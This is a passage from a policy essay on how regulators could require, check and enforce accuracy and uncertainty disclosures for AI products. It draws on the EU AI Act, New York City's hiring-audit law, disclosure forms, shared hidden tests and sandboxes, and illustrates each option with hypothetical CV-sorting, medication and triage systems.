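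New training can change the rate quickly. The rate was 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its later GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy did not fall. This fits the view that models guess partly because of how developers train them, though the two models probably differ in many other ways. Declining to answer below a single threshold is still much less informative than giving a calibrated percentage beside each answer, because a model could decline at sensible moments and sound equally sure of everything else.

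### Uncertainty estimates and the AI Act's computing threshold

In *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024) propose requiring developers of general-purpose models to build in confidence estimates. They find a role for these estimates in most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses. Under Article 9, low confidence could help a provider find and record likely errors. Under Articles 13 and 14, the estimates could help deployers interpret the output and human overseers identify which outputs to check. Under Article 15, they could measure accuracy for each case, whereas ordinary metrics give only an average.

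They also describe how trying to make a model more reliable could subject its developer to the Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk. One common way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several copies of a model, typically five, and measure how far their outputs differ. If one copy takes 3 × 10^24 operations to train, five take 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the Act's threshold of 10^25 for systemic risk.

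The proposal is sound as advice, but the Act does not require it. Articles 9 to 15 bind the start-up with the CV sorter, not the company behind its model, and they do not clearly oblige even the start-up to show a confidence value. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova acknowledge that a wrong output can come with high confidence, particularly when new cases differ from the training data, so confidence values cannot replace the declared accuracy.

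The dilemma applies only to methods that add computation during training, because the Article 51 threshold counts nothing else. Collecting repeated answers, reading the word probabilities and building conformal lists all happen after training, so they add nothing to the count. Some of the methods in the proposal also do most of their extra computation after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, for example, the model answers 10 to 50 times with randomly chosen parts switched off.

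For methods that do need more training, the answer depends on which activities count. Recital 111 includes those "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as fine-tuning. Training a model to state its confidence probably qualifies. The developer of an ensemble could argue that its copies add reliability but no new capabilities, though relying on that argument would be risky. If the argument failed, Article 52 would still let the developer try to show that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

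Few developers would be in that position. A five-copy ensemble changes the legal status only of models that take between 2 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations to train, since larger models are already above the threshold. If teaching a model to give calibrated answers adds 1% to the operations needed to train it, only a model already within 1% of the threshold is affected.

Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova ask whether regulators should leave such computation out of the count. An exemption would help very few developers, and it would give others a reason to label ordinary training as work on uncertainty. The cost of using the finished model is a bigger obstacle. If the start-up pays two cents to run an application through its CV sorter, running it ten times costs 20 cents, and the start-up can send applications with mixed verdicts to a recruiter. The developer of a free chatbot with hundreds of millions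 of users would find it hard to afford ten times the computing, so it has more reason to train the model to decline questions it is unsure about on the first run.

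## How regulators could respond

Regulators have to write rules while much about AI's accuracy and uncertainty is still difficult to measure. Their options differ mainly in who has to measure, what a company must publish with a figure, and what happens to a product without one. New York City has already tried requiring the publication of test results for one kind of AI, and its experience is relevant to most of these options.

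### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers in the city from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

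The main published metric is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American discrimination law uses 0.8 as a rule of thumb for when to investigate, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The ratio does not measure accuracy, since a tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1.

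For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other sectors may differ.

This low count does not prove that employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether any of these applies, so two companies can use the same tool and only one has to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that publishes no audit has no covered tool or is hiding a bad audit, which the study calls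 "null compliance".

The published results probably overrepresent favorable audits. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding the audit may have been less legally risky for those clients, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a federal discrimination case.

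Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called the enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. That department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

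*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It may still become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner from the FTC, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities.

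*Null Compliance* recommends that the duty cover any software whose purpose is to turn applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give the result. It also suggests a common public register of audits, a minimum ratio, and figures for human recruiters, since a candidate who avoids the software may face a more biased recruiter.

The AI Act comes closer to this because its high-risk list describes systems by their purpose. But Article 6 lets a provider conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The start-up with the CV sorter could not use this exception because it does not apply to systems that profile people.

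### Making the builder of the product responsible

Regulators could keep the accuracy duty where the AI Act puts it, on the provider of the finished product, who knows what cases it has to handle. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, criticises the Act for treating systemic risk as a property of models, when harm also depends on where and how people use them. That criticism would apply even more strongly to a rule that treated accuracy as a property of models.

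Under this option, the model company would have to give builders only the information they need for their own tests. A useful minimum would be the exact model version, notice before it changes, results on similar tasks, and a warning if training included public tests that the builder might use. Schnurr (2025) adds in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* that the instructions for the finished product should explain how the model fits into the product and how other processing affects the output. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, with support from several members, including Amazon and Microsoft.

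Builders, many of them small, bear the cost of testing. NIST's draft "TEVV-Athlon" framework is a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). It would help with planning, but it would not pay for the recruiters or pharmacists who have to judge the answers.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) objects that the Act requires accuracy only in high-risk uses and leaves out many others that matter, such as summarising legal documents or advising on health. (It also lists evaluating CVs, but the Act does cover that when employers do it to recruit.)

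Legislators could meet that objection by requiring a test for each sensitive use that a product's marketing promotes or that makes up, say, more than 2% of its conversations. They would not have to ask for the model's overall accuracy. Companies would argue about how to classify conversations, but a rule based on actual use would avoid New York's mistake of letting companies exempt themselves by describing the product differently.

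### Publishing the method with the figure

A regulator can require companies to describe their tests without deciding which test is best. This is useful because, according to NIST, consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluation are "only beginning to emerge", and the International Network's guidance does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results.

A declaration for the medication chatbot could look like this:

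| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Metric | Share of questions answered correctly, as judged by two pharmacists |
| Cases | 500 questions drawn at random from those customers asked in September 2026 |
| Result | 450 right, 30 wrong, 20 declined |
| Accuracy and 95% confidence interval | 90% (87.4% to 92.6%) |
| Version and date | Product 4.2, tested on 12 October 2026 |
| Tester | The provider, with no outside confirmation |
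| Valid until | The next model update, or 1 April 2027 at the latest |

The number of declined questions matters because a rival chatbot could also answer 450 questions correctly but decline 45 and get only five wrong. Both would declare 90% accuracy, but about 6% of the first chatbot's definite answers would be wrong, compared with about 1% of the second's.

Several proposals from 2026 would add to such a form. *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* proposes that every score have a stated scope and an expiry date. *Evaluation Cards* records whether the developer or someone else reported a score, and whether anyone else has reported the same score. *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends that companies using benchmarks to show legal compliance disclose how difficult the questions are, who wrote the hardest ones, any checks for contamination, and when the test was last updated.

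When companies don't have this information, *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) suggests that they should state what they don't know. An evaluator that has not controlled for contamination can write "not controlled", and readers can discount the score accordingly. A rule that accepts such entries would take little work to follow, since a company that has run a test already knows most of the answers.

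A company can fully disclose how it ran a bad test. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) proposes a scoring scheme for disclosure and acknowledges that a paper could get full marks for an experiment that used the wrong benchmark or a contaminated model. Few patients would read the form, but researchers, competitors and hospital buyers would, and they could challenge a weak test if they knew how the company ran it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* calls transparency a weak instrument but a precondition for stronger ones.

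Governments could start with the developers they fund. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) argues that developers who receive substantial computing support from the Indian state should have to report their scores on a set of benchmarks and the conditions of the tests. Outsiders would repeat at least some of the tests, and developers would rerun them after updating their models.

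### Shared tests that developers have not seen

Public bodies could also run the tests themselves. Schnurr suggests standard test data and procedures for particular fields. Metrology institutes, the public bodies that maintain measurement standards, are obvious candidates to develop them.

NIST, which does this job in the United States, began in August 2026 by launching the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme. The programme tests models in a closed environment on data that their developers have not seen (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). It starts with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the launch comes amid growing demand from policymakers for independent testing. But the programme is still far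 from testing medication advice or CV sorting.

Sharing a test avoids duplicated work. If three recruiters each spend five minutes on each of 1,000 applications, building a test set for CV sorters takes 250 hours. Ten companies doing this separately would need 2,500 hours, and buyers still could not compare the results. But the institute would have to replace the applications regularly and limit how often a company may submit its product, so that nobody can tune a product to the test.

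Secrecy is the main difficulty, because a company that fails a hidden test cannot check whether the questions were fair. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which concerns attempts to get around models' safety rules, says that credible testing needs open methods, but that the more prompts a tester publishes, the harder it is to show that developers did not train on them. The paper recommends publishing overall results and giving detailed evidence only to the affected companies and authorised reviewers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* similarly says that procedures should be open but that questions in current use need not be. An institute could also publish each set of questions when it retires it.

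A shared score would help buyers compare products, as official fuel consumption figures do for cars, but a provider would still need its own figure for the use for which it sells its product.

### Checking answers after sale

Some regulators may prefer to rely less on figures measured before launch and more on regular checks afterwards. Schnurr recommends that deployers report problems to the provider, including problems less serious than the incidents that providers must report to authorities under the AI Act. The provider would then update the instructions for all its customers. Schnurr argues that this would reduce the need for providers to foresee every risk.

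Suppose the medication chatbot's maker has pharmacists check 200 random answers a month. If the declared accuracy of 90% is still right, they should find about 20 mistakes. A rule could require the company to correct its declared figure when they find 29 or more. If accuracy were still 90%, chance alone would trigger a correction about once every three years. If accuracy had fallen to 85%, the checks would reveal the fall in the first month about 60% of the time and within two months about 84% of the time. At five minutes an answer, the checks take about 17 hours a month.

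This could miss a serious problem in a small area such as children's doses, as random checks of a bank's chatbot could. The company could check an extra 100 answers on that subject each month and report the results separately.

The more serious objection is that customers suffer the consequences of mistakes while the company gathers its evidence. Checks after sale are therefore a poor replacement for testing before sale, at least where a mistake can injure someone. They suit problems that no affordable test would have found, such as a rare drug interaction or a change in how people phrase their questions.

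### Policing only the claims that companies make

American law mostly lets companies choose whether to publish an accuracy figure, but punishes them if they publish one they cannot support. This approach puts little burden on honest companies and avoids compelling companies to publish meaningless figures. It appeals to people who think AI testing is too immature for a general duty to disclose accuracy.

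Its main weakness is that it rewards companies for not measuring. New York City councillors introduced a possible remedy, the UNCAP Act, on 12 November 2026. WilmerHale explains that the city's consumer department currently has to complete a long rule-making process before it can act against an unconscionable practice. The bill would let it act sooner against practices that unfairly exploit a consumer's lack of knowledge. Using vague promises to sell worried patients an untested chatbot might qualify, though no court has considered the question.

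An agency that polices accuracy claims also needs staff who can judge whether an accuracy test is sound. New York's hiring audits were public, but the department still missed most of the problems the Comptroller's staff found. A regulator could make tests easier to judge by requiring any company that advertises an accuracy figure to publish its method too, as Texas required of Pieces. A few more companies might then choose not to advertise a figure, but the figures still advertised would be useful.

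### Excluding or postponing

American bank supervisors left generative AI out of their guidance on model risk, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules because the standards were not ready. Delay is defensible because a start-up that has to choose its own test methods now may pay lawyers to defend them and then have to repeat the work when a standard appears.

Critics of the EU's postponement disagree about whether the Act's requirements are too strict. AlgorithmWatch objects in *The AI Omnibus* that companies can sell potentially harmful systems for longer without safeguards, including those on accuracy. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the problem is the Act's design. She argues that standards meant to cover healthcare, policing and education alike will be nearly useless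 for some of them, whatever the deadline. She adds that companies may still be waiting for standards when the new dates arrive, and that uncertainty favours those with the most lawyers. The Good Lobby also argues that a delay is not a solution when the rules may be too complicated to work.

In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli disputes the reason given for the delay. Because harmonised standards are voluntary, the Act could legally apply without them. But it could not work without national enforcement authorities, which several member states had not finished setting up. On this view, governments were partly putting off the consequences of being late themselves.

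The EU could have postponed less by requiring providers to file their test documentation from the original date, while allowing them to write "not measured" and give a reason. The start-up would have avoided the risk of a fine for choosing the wrong metric, and the authorities would have learned which products nobody had tested. That information would also have helped the people writing the standards.

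An exclusion without an end date is worse than a delay, because nobody has to revisit the exclusion. Khutsishvili wants AI law to treat its categories as provisional and revise them regularly. A regulator could apply that idea by letting each exclusion lapse after two years unless it publishes reasons to renew the exclusion.

### Requiring evidence before use

New York City's Local Law 144 formally bans untested hiring tools, and the FDA keeps many medical products off the market until their makers have shown evidence. The city's law requires only an audit, whatever the result. A stricter rule would also require a minimum level of accuracy.

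For high-risk systems, Schnurr proposes setting that minimum at the accuracy of the average person doing the same task, or of an existing non-AI system if one is commonly used and better than people. Other AI systems would raise the minimum only once their accuracy had been established for a reasonable period, so that one exceptional product would not immediately make all its rivals illegal. A provider whose system fell short could still sell it by proving that its benefits outweigh its risks.

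Comparing a program with people is difficult because it can be better on one measure and worse on another. Suppose the average recruiter picks out 75% of suitable applicants and turns away 85% of unsuitable ones. The strict version of the CV sorter picks out fewer suitable applicants (60%) but turns away more unsuitable ones (95%), while the lenient version picks out more suitable applicants (90%) but turns away fewer unsuitable ones (80%). A regulator who wants to protect applicants would set a minimum for the share of suitable applicants picked out, but would also need to limit the share of unsuitable applicants let through, because otherwise a program that invited everybody would pass.

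When there are no accepted criteria for measuring an AI system's accuracy, Schnurr suggests asking whether the system is accurate enough to avoid causing risks to its intended users. For a CV sorter, this test would not cover the applicants, who bear the risk, because the intended users are recruiters. The test would have to cover everyone the output affects.

A ban also harms people if the product would have done better than the humans it assists or replaces. Suppose human call handlers catch 92% of emergencies and the triage assistant would catch 97%. For every 10,000 emergencies during the ban, the handlers would miss 800, which is 500 more than the assistant would. Nobody can know this before the trial, so a ban is defensible only if companies have a lawful way to collect the evidence.

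The AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test products under an authority's supervision. Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer. Participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith are safe from fines, but they remain liable for any harm and get little else in return. The 2026 amendments gave member states until August 2027 to have a sandbox running, and created an EU-level one with priority for smaller companies.

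In such a trial, the triage assistant could listen to real calls and record its assessment while a human handler made every decision. Callers would face no extra risk, and the company could later compare both assessments with what hospitals found. This would test the assistant's assessments but not its questioning, because the handler would ask the questions. The next stage would have to let the assistant talk to callers, with a handler listening and ready to take over.
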